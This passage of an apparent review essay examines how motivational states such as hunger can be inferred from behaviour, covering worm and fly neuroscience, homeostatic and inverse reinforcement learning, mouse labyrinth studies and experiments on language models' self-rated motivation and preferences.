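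| What the worm has | *str-44* (McLachlan and colleagues) | *daf-7* in ASJ (Boor and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Food it can eat | Low | Off |
| Bacteria it cannot swallow | Intermediate | On |
| Food on the lid, which it can only smell | Intermediate | Off |
| No food | High | Off |

The worms in the last three rows have all eaten nothing. A researcher using *str-44* to measure hunger would rank those with no food as the hungriest, but one using *daf-7* would rank them with the fed worms. *daf-7* turns on only when a worm detects a soluble substance from bacteria but gets no bacteria to eat. Boor and colleagues suggest that it contributes to a state of "unmet need". This state may be broader than hunger, because male worms also turn on *daf-7* in these neurons when they search for mates.

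### Peptides that end a meal

Thoma and colleagues (2023), in *On the origin of appetite*, looked for a satiety signal in the jellyfish *Cladonema*, which has nerve cells but no brain like a fly's or a mouse's. They compared gene activity in hungry and fed jellyfish and tested peptides on hungry ones. A peptide called GLWamide reduced feeding by stopping the tentacle contractions that bring captured prey to the mouth. GLWamide levels rose after the jellyfish ate.

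Fruit flies have a satiety peptide, MIP, that is related to GLWamide. The researchers found that either peptide could replace the other and suppress feeding in both species. They concluded that these satiety signals have a common origin, which would have to predate the split between the ancestors of jellyfish and flies. If they are right, some of the mechanisms that regulate meals are older than brains. But GLWamide acts on a particular movement, and a jellyfish with limp tentacles would also eat less, so reduced feeding alone doesn't show satiety. It is reasonable to call GLWamide a satiety signal because it rises after a meal, though even that is evidence of a brake on eating, like the one Dethier found.

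The results of peptide experiments can also depend on how observers score the behaviour. *Suppressive effects of dRYamides on feeding behavior of the blowfly, Phormia regina* reports that fewer flies extended the proboscis to sugar after being injected with peptides called dRYamides. The researchers counted only full extensions, which even strong sugar sometimes produced in only about 75% of flies. When half extensions were included, 100% of flies responded. A peptide that made every fly respond a little less vigorously could therefore look like one that stopped some flies from responding at all.

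Removing a source of satiety signals can make an animal overeat even when it isn't short of nutrients. *Dietary L-Glu sensing by enteroendocrine cells adjusts food intake* describes an experiment that prevented fruit flies from developing most of the hormone-producing cells in their guts. These flies ate more than normal flies but had the same weight and the same levels of glucose, protein and fat. The cells grew back, and by the tenth day of adulthood the flies were eating normally, so a permanent defect probably didn't cause the overeating. However, food also passed through the guts of the flies faster when the cells were missing. The flies may have eaten more because their guts emptied sooner, in which case the missing hormones affected hunger only indirectly.

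### Anderson and Adolphs's marks of a central state

A process that affects eating may still be a simple reflex. David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions across Species*, proposed features that distinguish a central state from a reflex. They had emotions in mind, but one can also look for these features in hunger:

- **Persistence:** the state outlasts whatever caused it.
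- **Scaling:** a stronger cause produces a stronger response.
- **Generalisation:** different causes can bring on the state, and it changes responses to things other than its cause.
- **Valence:** the state makes the animal approach or avoid something, as if it were good or bad.

The features are stronger evidence of a motivational state together than separately. A wind-up toy has persistence and scaling, because it keeps moving after someone lets go of the key and runs longer if they turned the key more. But it doesn't avoid anything, and winding it doesn't change how it responds to a noise.

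Tee, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response*, looked for these features in *C. elegans*. They put worms on a small patch of bacteria and passed an alternating current through the dish. At 30 volts the worms moved two to three times as fast, and after a shock of only five seconds they stayed fast for a minute and a half. The current can't have driven their muscles directly after it stopped, and five seconds of it did not measurably warm the dish. Changes to the worms' neuropeptide signalling altered how long the response lasted, which suggests that something in the nervous system sustains it.

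The evidence for scaling is less clear. Tee and colleagues conclude that the response scales with the strength of the shock, but at 75 volts most worms slowed down during the shock and sped up only when it ended. An observer who measured speed only during the shock would have thought that the stronger shock had less effect.

The researchers also conclude that the response has negative valence. Shocked worms left their food, which worms on a good patch seldom do, but this is weak evidence by itself because a fast-moving worm might easily run off the patch without avoiding anything. The patch was 3 by 10 millimetres, and a worm moving at 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres a second covers 18 to 27 millimetres in a minute and a half. It matters more whether shocked worms keep going at the edge of the food where others would turn back. The researchers also tracked worms crossing the edges of stripes of bacteria.

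They claim three of the four features and leave out generalisation. Testing for it would mean checking whether a shocked worm also reacts more strongly to touch, for example, or ignores an attractive smell. Fruit flies provide better evidence of generalisation. Devineni and Scaplen describe experiments in which repeated puffs of air made flies more active for about ten minutes. The flies remained unusually sensitive to startling stimuli even after their activity had returned to normal, so their state involved more than running about.

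A fasted animal would probably pass these tests for hunger more easily. Its state lasts for hours, grows with the length of the fast, and changes responses to smells, tastes and temperature. But many states, including fear and sexual arousal, share the four features, so only the direction of the behaviour, towards food, identifies the state as hunger.

### One hunger or several?

As researchers have traced these effects into the nervous system, hunger has come to look less like a single state. In fruit flies, sugar-sensing neurons become more sensitive after six hours or less without food, while bitter-sensing neurons take at least a day to become less sensitive. Different chemical signals cause the two changes. Some neurons that make octopamine, a chemical related to adrenaline, are necessary for a starved fly's restlessness but not for its extra eating.

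These findings don't rule out a single hunger state. In Miller's diagram, several effects branch out from one state, so blocking one branch should leave the others intact. Insulin, which signals that a fly is well fed, affects both its response to food odours and its restlessness, so a fall in insulin is a plausible common cause of several branches. Sayin, Boehm and colleagues (2018) report in *Internal State Dependent Odor Processing and Perception* that keeping insulin signalling permanently on in a fly's smell neurons abolished its approach to a food odour.

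Comparing mated flies with protein-deprived ones raises a more serious challenge. Female fruit flies eat more yeast, their main source of protein, if they lack protein or if they have mated. Mating has this effect through a peptide in the male's semen, even when researchers prevent the female from producing eggs. The appetite therefore begins before the need for extra protein, which may never arise, so it is a motivational state but a doubtful case of a drive.

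Measures of hunger for yeast disagree about whether deprivation or mating raises it more, but they should agree if both worked by raising a single hunger. Mating makes a female fly more likely to stop at a patch of yeast. Deprivation greatly increases stopping in mated females but does not increase it in virgins. By this measure, the mated flies are hungrier. However, deprivation strengthens the response of taste neurons to yeast and mating does not, so by that measure the deprived flies are hungrier. A small effect that the experiments missed, or a cause that affects only one of the measures, might explain the conflict. Otherwise, at least two internal conditions must be involved. Devineni and Scaplen think the two may converge on one circuit or act through separate ones.

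Weaver, Raju and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral dissection of hunger states in Drosophila*, suggest that hunger may also be of two kinds, one driven by need and the other by how pleasant the food is. They found that longer feeding was a sign of the second kind, and that it depended on a circuit involving the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning. eLife's *How fruit flies feast for pleasure as well as necessity* calls the evidence compelling. "Pleasure" here refers to eating more than the flies need, and the experiments do not show that they enjoy it.

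A single deficit can also lead to different behaviour. In *Multisite regulation integrates multimodal context in sensory circuits*, Thapliyal, Beets and Glauser (2023) starved worms at two temperatures. At 15°C the worms dispersed along gently curving paths. At 25°C they moved faster and turned more, so they got equally far from their starting point while also searching the area nearby, and they were better at finding a drop of food. The researchers treat these as two behavioural states, but they could equally be one hunger that leads to different ways of searching at different temperatures.

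Someone who makes a functional attribution can accept all these mechanisms and still say that the animals are hungry. *Neural basis of hunger-driven behaviour in Drosophila* describes hunger as setting the goal of getting food, which an animal can pursue by any means it has. If that is what hunger is, it doesn't matter which cells or chemicals produce it, and these can differ even between mice. Luquet, Perez and colleagues found in 2005 that adult mice starved when the researchers destroyed their AgRP neurons, while mice that lost the same neurons soon after birth grew up eating almost normally, evidently because something else had taken over the neurons' role.

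This reply works only once someone has specified the role. If the role is just to make a fly seek and eat yeast, both the mated and the deprived fly have the state. If the state must also begin with a shortage of protein and end when the shortage does, the mated fly may not have it. Neither definition is mistaken, but they lead to different predictions about when the fly will stop eating.

Defining hunger as one of its mechanisms creates a different problem. The peptide sNPF makes starved flies more attracted to vinegar, and when researchers block its action, starved flies respond to vinegar as fed flies do. Yet removing its receptor from the smell neurons does not reduce starved flies' attraction to ethyl acetate, another food odour. A researcher who defined hunger as sNPF signalling would have to call these flies sated, even though they were starved and still attracted to the smell of food.

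## Could behaviour alone ever settle the matter?

We can check a guess about an artificial agent's motivational state against its program, whereas no biologist has a complete description of a fly to check a guess about its hunger. Whoever wrote the program knows whether the agent keeps track of a shortage, so we can compare that with what an observer would conclude from the agent's behaviour.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, designed an agent with a built-in deficit. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out actions and comes to prefer those that bring the most reward. Reward is just a number, and in most such programs the programmer decides how much each outcome is worth. Keramati and Gutkin calculate it from the state of a simulated body instead. Each variable in the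 body, such as glucose or temperature, has a set point, and the agent's drive is

*D* = (Σ |set point − level|^*n*)^(1/*m*)

where the sum runs over all the variables, and *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive grows with a shortage. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers *D*.

Suppose that energy is the only variable, *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, so that *D* is the square of the deficit. If the agent is 40 units short, a meal of 10 units lowers *D* from 1,600 to 900 and is worth 700. If it is 10 units short, the same meal lowers *D* from 100 to 0 and is worth 100. The meal is therefore worth seven times as much to the agent with the larger deficit, so we should expect that agent to work harder for it.

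Even with this simple agent, behaviour can be a poor guide to the food deficit. Suppose the agent is 10 units short of food and 40 units short of water. The meal now lowers *D* only from about 1,603 to 1,600, so it is worth about 3 instead of 100. An observer who offered only food might conclude that the agent wasn't hungry, and might make the same mistake with Verplanck and Hayes's thirsty rats.

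Keramati and Gutkin also simulated an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not a key that sent water straight to the stomach. The simulated agent did the same, because it uses taste to estimate how much an outcome will reduce its drive. It stopped pecking the second key while it was still short of water, and an observer who counted pecks would have called it sated.

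### An agent that eats by the clock

Suppose the agent's energy deficit grows by 10 units an hour, a meal provides 40 units, and getting a meal takes effort equivalent to 1,000 units of reward. Once an hour the agent decides whether to eat, considering only that meal. A meal is worth 800 units of reward when the agent is 30 units short of energy and 1,600 when it is 40 units short, so it eats every four hours, at 8:00, 12:00, 16:00 and so on. A second agent eats at those times without tracking its deficit.

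The two agents leave the same record, so an observer could watch a million of each for a year and find no difference. But if an experimenter feeds both agents 20 units at 10:00, the clock agent still eats at 12:00, while the deficit agent waits until 14:00.

This rules out the clock but not every alternative to a deficit. An agent whose timer restarts whenever it eats would also wait until 14:00. So would an agent that eats when its stomach is empty, if its stomach empties by 10 units an hour. The table gives the time of each agent's next meal after different snacks at 10:00. The filler takes up as much room as food but provides no energy.

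| What the agent responds to | No snack | 20 units of food | 10 units of food | 20 units of filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy deficit | 12:00 | 14:00 | 13:00 | 12:00 |
| Clock | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 | 12:00 |
| Time since it last ate anything | 12:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 | 14:00 |
| Empty stomach | 12:00 | 14:00 | 13:00 | 14:00 |

No single test separates all four agents, but the last two tests together do.

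Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine its hidden quantities uniquely. An observer can't identify what makes these agents eat from records of their undisturbed behaviour. Recording more agents in the same conditions doesn't help, because identifiability depends on which situations the observer samples.

Keramati and Gutkin propose a test of this kind to distinguish their agent from an older model, in which an animal acts only when its level falls below the set point. In simulations, a lever delivers 1 gram per press for an hour and 0.125 grams per press after that. Both agents press steadily during the first hour. When the portion shrinks, the older model switches directly to a higher steady rate. Keramati and Gutkin's agent still predicts a large portion at first, so it waits as long as usual before pressing. It then presses in a rapid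 burst before settling at a higher rate than in the first hour.

Acting by the clock doesn't prove that an agent has no drive, either. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a warning signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agent learned to do this too, although its only reward was a reduction in drive. Such an agent might also learn to eat at noon, before it was short of anything, if food was never available in the afternoon.

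### Working backwards from actions to values

The table compares four explanations that someone had already thought of. Inverse reinforcement learning is a more general approach, in which a program searches for the rewards that would best explain an agent's actions. Many of these methods assume that the agent chooses an action *a* in a situation *s* with probability

P(*a*) = e^*Q*(*s*, *a*) / Σ e^*Q*(*s*, *b*)

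where the sum runs over all the actions *b* that are available. *Q* is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking an action, with later rewards counting for less. If an agent chooses food over rest 73% of the time, *Q* must be higher for food by log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The choices reveal only this gap, so the two values could be 5 and 4 or 105 and 104. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, note that infinitely many sets of rewards are consistent with any observed behaviour.

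Some of this ambiguity is as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but some of it affects what we would say the agent is after. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that one can change an agent's rewards in a particular way without changing what it is best for the agent to do. The method is called potential shaping. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, add

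γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to its reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. When the agent enters a state, it gains γ times that state's potential. When it leaves one step later, it loses the potential itself, which the extra step of discounting has reduced by the same factor γ, so the two cancel. Over the whole path only −Φ(starting state) remains, and the agent can't change that by anything it does. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is sure to preserve the best behaviour in every environment.

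Two accounts of hunger differ in this way. In one, the agent receives Keramati and Gutkin's reward, the fall in *D*, so it seeks relief. In the other, the agent gets no reward for eating but incurs a penalty of (1 − γ)*D* at every step, so it tries to escape a constant discomfort. Potential shaping with Φ = −*D* turns the second agent's rewards into the first's.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and both agents are 40 units short. They can eat one 10-unit meal either now or one step later. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume their deficits don't otherwise change.

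| Agent | Total if it eats now | Total if it eats one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks relief | 700 | 630 |
| Escapes discomfort | −900 | −970 |

Both agents do better by 70 if they eat now. Keramati and Gutkin proved in general that an agent that maximises its discounted relief also minimises its discounted drive. No record of these agents' choices, however long or varied, could show an observer which of the two had made them.

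Watching agents learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with suitably different estimates of what its actions are worth. Under a broad range of rules for choosing actions, the two behave indistinguishably throughout learning.

Whether such ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to know, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Someone who only wants to predict the next meal can use either account. They can also attribute hunger in the functional sense, because in both agents *D* rises with missed meals, leads to eating and falls with food. But an observer has reason to care about the difference if they want to know whether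 the agent was badly off while it waited, although neither number is evidence of a feeling.

### Failing at the opposite goal

The results so far assume that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They focus mainly on learning what people value, but their argument applies to any agent. They divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent values, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*).

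Consider one agent that values being fed and always chooses the best way to achieve it. Another values starving and always chooses the worst way to achieve that, which is to eat. In symbols, the second agent has the reward function −*R* and a planner −*p* that reverses whatever values it receives, so

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*)

The two reversals cancel in every situation, so the agents would also respond in the same way to an early meal, a small snack or a stomach full of filler. A third possibility is a planner that ignores values and follows fixed instructions. The clock agent was a simple version, and it failed the early-meal test, but a longer list of instructions could cover that case too. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

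Preferring the simplest explanation may not rule out an agent that is bent on starving but hopeless at it, even though that explanation seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the rewards. On this measure, the reversed agent is hardly more complex than the sensible one, because the program needs only two extra minus signs. The agent that follows instructions is nearly as simple as possible, because its program needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every other explanation has to generate too. They acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single symbol stood for the sensible explanation, but they argue that it should hold in any reasonable language.

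This result weakens claims about hunger less than claims about values. The competent agent and the reversed one differ in whether they value the food, but both have a state that begins after missed meals, leads to eating and ends with food. If attributing hunger to an agent means only that it has such a state, the attribution is true of both.

The agent that follows instructions is a bigger problem for inferring hunger from behaviour, because a plain list need not contain any state like hunger. But the list would have to be enormous. If an experimenter can feed or not feed an agent at each of 24 hours, the list needs an entry for each of the 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible histories. The deficit agent stores a single number. A much shorter program with the same behaviour as the list would probably have to keep some running total of what the agent had eaten, which would serve the same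 function as hunger.

### What an observer can add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about the agent's values or competence that observation cannot supply. Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the agent usually chooses well and sometimes slips at random. Evolution doesn't justify this assumption for animals, even though an animal that was bad at feeding itself would die, because natural selection acts on what animals do and the reversed agent feeds itself perfectly well. A better reason to assume competence is that the reversed agent needs two faults that cancel exactly, which seems unlikely in an animal. The assumption is still risky when mistakes are systematic. For example, a rat that can't work out how to use a lever would seem not to value the food to an observer who assumed it was competent.

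Observing an agent in new environments removes a different kind of ambiguity. Suppose an animal always walks down a dark passage to reach its food. It might value the food or the darkness, and a brightly lit short cut would help to show which. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh, who found that an observer who could see an optimally behaving agent in every possible kind of environment could work out its rewards up to a harmless change of scale. This depends on how one defines the rewards. If they can depend on the change from one state to the next, as relief does, potential shaping can change the rewards without changing the best behaviour in any environment.

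People who watch artificial agents readily infer goals that nobody programmed. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice. One inference was that the agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. The mistake is understandable because an agent that falls into a hole never reaches the exit, so an agent rewarded only for reaching the exit also learns to avoid the holes. Making the holes harmless would separate the two goals. The study was small, and Hilpert and colleagues suspect that asking what was going on in the agent's "brain" encouraged viewers to see it as human-like.

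Knowing the mechanism can settle questions that no change to the environment can. An engineer could set the deficit agent's stored deficit to 40 without withholding food, and the agent would eat at its next opportunity, whereas the clock agent has no stored deficit to set. The engineer could detect the reversed agent by giving its planner new values and checking whether it chose the best action or the worst. Activating the neurons that make a mouse eat resembles the first test, but nobody has a complete program of the mouse to consult afterwards.

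### Thirst in a labyrinth

Several groups have used inverse reinforcement learning to look for changing goals in real animals. They used the same recordings, in which ten mice with restricted access to water explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth had 127 locations, and a port at the end of one path supplied water at most once every 90 seconds.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, described the mice's rewards with a small number of "goal maps", each of which gives every location a value. The total reward at a location is

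reward at time *t* = Σ (weight of map *k* at time *t*) × (value of the location on map *k*)

where the weights change smoothly. In a simulation with known goals, the method recovered both the maps and the changing weights, after the researchers adjusted for constants and scales that behaviour can't reveal. For the thirsty mice, it found one map with a high value at the water port and another with a high value at home. Water was worth more when a mouse entered, and home was worth more after about six seconds.

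Ashwood and colleagues suggest that the mice entered because they were thirsty and that satiation and fatigue later set in. But six seconds is a short time to become tired, and the way the port worked could also explain why the mice left. After a drink, a mouse could get no more for 90 seconds, so it had a good reason to leave even if it was still thirsty.

A second group of ten mice had not been short of water, and their records produced a home map and an "explore" map but no water map. This difference does not show that thirst was responsible for the water map, because the second group's labyrinth had no water port, so even a very thirsty mouse could not have gone to it. Comparing thirsty and non-thirsty mice in the same labyrinth would be much more informative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions research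 that compared fed and unfed worms and found that they respond to temperature with different strategies.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the smoothly changing weights with abrupt switches between goals. Their method predicted the mice's movements better than Ashwood and colleagues' method did, and they concluded that a mouse's intentions change in steps. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the switches. In a simulation, their method did better even when both methods allowed only one unchanging goal, so part of its advantage came from how it calculates rewards.

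Zhu and colleagues' model, like an ordinary hidden Markov model, does not account for how long a mouse has been away from water. Ke and colleagues let the chance of switching goals depend on where the mouse is, reasoning that a mouse far from the water port has probably been away for some time and may be thirsty again. They also let rewards depend on the places the mouse has just visited, and their model outperformed versions without this history.

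Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, used a small neural network that keeps a running summary of everything the animal has done in that stretch of the record. It found goals that they called water, home and explore. Its average log-likelihood on new records was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the model by Ke and colleagues. If these are natural logarithms for single moves, the new model typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, and the earlier model about 48%. The number of goals was partly the researchers' choice. Predictions kept improving as the researchers added more goals, but they settled on three because the gains were levelling off and this made comparison with the earlier model easier.

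Sheng and colleagues also tested their method on an artificial agent with a hidden "frustration" counter. The agent heads for a goal on a 25-square grid, and the counter rises by one each time it hits a barrier. Each rise adds 15 percentage points to the chance that the agent will switch goals, up to 90%. Switching resets the counter to zero. From 1,024 records of movement, the method inferred switches that closely followed the hidden counter. Zhu and colleagues' method, which has no memory of earlier barriers, predicted the agent's moves almost as well but was less accurate about what the agent valued after giving up. A model can therefore predict behaviour well while misrepresenting the state behind it.

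The counter was easy to find because it depended only on barriers that appeared in the record. A mouse's thirst also depends on how much it drank before the recording began and how much water it has lost since, neither of which appears in a list of locations. An experimenter could test the inferred "water" goal by giving some mice a drink just before they enter the labyrinth. If the goal reflects thirst, it should be weaker in those mice. If they are only following a habitual route to the port, they should head for it as before.

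## Do language models show motivation in their reports, choices and effort?

Researchers can have a complete record of the text a language model is working from, whereas much of what makes a mouse thirsty happens before anyone starts recording the mouse. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), a program draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. Its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same throughout. If two runs contain exactly the same text so far, including any instructions hidden from the user, the model computes the same probabilities for the next token, apart from tiny rounding differences.

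A model's condition partway through a run depends only on its weights and the text so far. This fits Skinner's view that psychologists should study an animal's history instead of its inner states. But a hidden state could still be useful for the reason Miller gave. If many different texts put a model into a condition that has the same effects on its choices, effort and answers about itself, one variable could predict all three.

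### What counts as an individual?

All runs of one model share the same weights, so a thousand runs are not like a thousand rats. Researchers can compare behaviour across several kinds of unit, and what the variation means depends on which kind they compare.

| Unit | What differs | What the variation could show |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the same prompt | Random draws of tokens | Chance, and later in a run perhaps a condition that the early draws set off |
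| Prompts | The text the model receives | How the model responds to different situations or instructions |
| Assigned characters | The role the prompt describes | How the model writes as different kinds of people |
| Training checkpoints (copies saved during training) | How much training the network has had | When a lasting tendency appeared, as in an animal's development |
| Separate models | Weights, and usually training data and methods | Lasting differences, like those between rovers and sitters |

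Researchers sometimes treat runs of a model as if they were separate people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of biased decisions, used 400 separate sessions with two models and called each session an "agent". Its statistical model gave each agent its own baseline, as if they were 400 human volunteers. The sessions can show how those two models respond to the prompts, but for a claim about language models in general, the sample size is two. The formula for repeated records of rats also applies here. If a researcher collects 1,000 runs from each of five models, and differences between models account for only a tenth of the variation, the 5,000 runs provide about as much information for a general claim as 50 independent runs.

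Separate language models aren't fully independent subjects. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that more capable models had more similar preferences, probably because their developers trained them on overlapping text. Agreement among ten models therefore counts as fewer than ten independent results, as it would among ten animals from one litter.

Assigned characters also make a model's motivation harder to infer. A model told to play a bored clerk may write short, grudging answers, but these show what the model has learned about bored clerks. A tendency that persists when the character changes is easier to attribute to the model itself. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models' value judgements stayed stable across many assigned characters.

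None of these comparisons quite tests whether one network's response to the same task changes with what has happened to it, which is the evidence needed to identify a motivational state. An experimenter could give a model different histories, such as a string of failures or successes, and then the same new task. The earlier text must not change the new task's instructions, or the model might simply be following different instructions.

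### A shortage that exists only in words

An ordinary language model also lacks the deficit that hunger begins with. The computer running it uses electricity, but the model's calculations don't depend on how much is left. A programmer could build in a deficit, as Keramati and Gutkin did for their simulated agent. A prompt could instead state that the battery is nearly flat, but then the shortage would exist only in the text. If the model then wrote a short answer, it might be conserving energy, or it might have inferred that the user wants one.

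Researchers have therefore mostly looked for motivation in a broader sense, asking whether anything makes a model favour some tasks or outcomes and work harder for them.

### Five models rate their motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, from explaining computer code to counting from one to a billion. The models were from the 2024 generation and included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model rated every task from 0 to 100 twice, in separate sessions. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88 and typically differed by about 5 points, though Llama 3.1's differed by about 16.

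In other sessions the models did the tasks, and GPT-4o scored the results on seven qualities, including completeness, effort and creativity. The average score correlated at 0.33 with ratings given before the task and at 0.41 with ratings given after it. Higher ratings also correlated with longer answers, but more weakly.

The researchers also had the models rate five aspects of each task. Factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together, put interest, challenge and value in a "want" factor, and mastery and fear in an "able" factor. The two factors were strongly correlated (0.66).

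To study choices, the researchers offered the models 1,500 pairs of tasks and told them to pick one from each pair and do it, but stopped them just before they started. When a model picked the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average. The strength of this link varied widely between models. According to the fitted equations, a 10-point advantage in rating raises the chance of picking a task from 50% to 75% for GPT-4o, but only to 55% for Llama 3.1.

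Finally, Nahum and colleagues added short prefixes to the tasks. One promised $1,000 for success, another threatened punishment, and a third described the task as probably too difficult and the effort as futile. When they attached one of these prefixes to one of the two tasks, the models chose that task this often:

| Model | Money | Punishment | Futility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 43.2% | 24.7% |
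| GPT-4o mini | 83.7% | 75.6% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0% | 78.6% | 0.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 50.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.9% | 62.5% | 2.4% |
| Average | 81.1% | 62.1% | 12.5% |

Without a prefix, the figure would be about 50%. Threats of punishment made some models choose a task more often but made GPT-4o choose it slightly less often. Prefixes meant to encourage the models raised the models' ratings, and discouraging prefixes lowered them more. The discouraging prefixes also shortened the answers and reduced their judged effort and quality. The encouraging prefixes had mixed effects on the work that varied by model.

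Nahum and colleagues conclude that the models "behave as if they have motivation", and that motivation is a coherent construct that organises the models' behaviour. They say they are not claiming that motivation exists as an internal state, but they also call it "an underlying mechanism" that influences choices and outputs, and such a mechanism would have to be something in the model. MacCorquodale and Meehl warned about this kind of move from a summary of behaviour to a claim about its cause. Many of the results fit the description of models behaving as if motivated, but the claim that motivation causes the behaviour needs evidence against other explanations.

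### What else could connect the ratings with the work?

The correlations between ratings and performance come from comparing different tasks, so anything that makes a task both unappealing and hard to do well could produce them. For example, no model could finish counting to a billion, because the researchers limited answers to 1,000 tokens. A model would score badly for completeness however eager it was, and it might rate the task low just because people find counting tedious. Other tasks require a body, or ask for something a model should refuse on ethical or legal grounds. Together with repetitive tasks such as counting, these make up as much as a quarter of the set.

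The type of task explained 68% of the variation in ratings. Suppose that type is the only connection between ratings and performance, and let *q* be the correlation between performance and the average rating for each type. Then

correlation between rating and performance = √0.68 × *q*

*q* has to be only 0.40 to produce the observed 0.33, which means the average ratings for the types would need to explain 16% of the variation in performance. That is easy to believe for a set of tasks that range from routine to impossible.

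A model's rating may also be partly a prediction of how well it will do, a possibility raised in the comments on the blog post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*. A model could learn to predict its performance without becoming more inclined to try.

Keeping the task the same would be more informative. An experimenter could ask a model to rate its motivation for a task and then do it in the same run, repeat this a hundred times, and check whether the runs with higher ratings produce better work. Nahum and colleagues could not make this comparison with their pre-task ratings, because they collected them in separate sessions from the work. The post-task ratings came from the same sessions as the work, but by then the model's answer was already in its context, so it could have rated its motivation low because it had refused or given up.

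The correlation of 0.88 between repeated ratings shows that the models weren't answering at random. It also means that roughly 88% of the variation in a model's ratings was between tasks and only 12% between runs. The ratings therefore look more like lasting preferences than signs of a changeable state.

The prefixes are better evidence of something changeable because they altered ratings and choices for the same tasks, so task type can't explain their effects. But the futility prefix included the phrase "no point in trying hard", and a model trained to follow instructions might treat that as a request to write less.

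Wording can also change a model's choices without being an instruction. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model chose a premium option more often after cues about pleasure than after cues about practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal one raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. Some cues were close to instructions on how to reason about the purchase, but they had only a moderate effect. Instruction-following may therefore plausibly explain the effect of the futility prefix, but it probably doesn't explain every effect of wording.

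If all the prefixes acted through one state, as in Miller's diagram, those that raised the ratings should also have raised effort. The discouraging prefixes lowered both, which is consistent with a single state, but the encouraging ones raised the ratings without reliably increasing effort. The models may already have been working about as hard as they could, so their effort could only fall. Alternatively, the promise of $1,000 may have changed little except what the models wrote about their motivation, since people usually say that money motivates them.

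Nahum and colleagues also have evidence that the models' ratings reflect human text. They asked 162 people to judge how motivating 60 of the tasks would be, either for a typical person or for an AI system. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the judgements about people and 0.39 with those about AI, although the two sets of human judgements were not clearly related to each other. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which the participants expected to appeal to people but not to an AI. A language model can't physically care for animals, so the rating probably reflects how people write about such work.

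Training on human text might still give a model a state that plays the causal role of motivation. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, argues that people often dismiss a performance as imitation when it comes from someone or something they assumed was incapable of it. His examples include the eighteenth-century reception of the poet Phillis Wheatley and debates about animals and language models. To test for this state, an experimenter could change what the model stands to gain while keeping the task the same, and see whether its work changes.

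### Coherent preferences

The experimenter first needs to know which outcomes a model prefers. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

They then fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and

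P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses the better outcome about 84% of the time.

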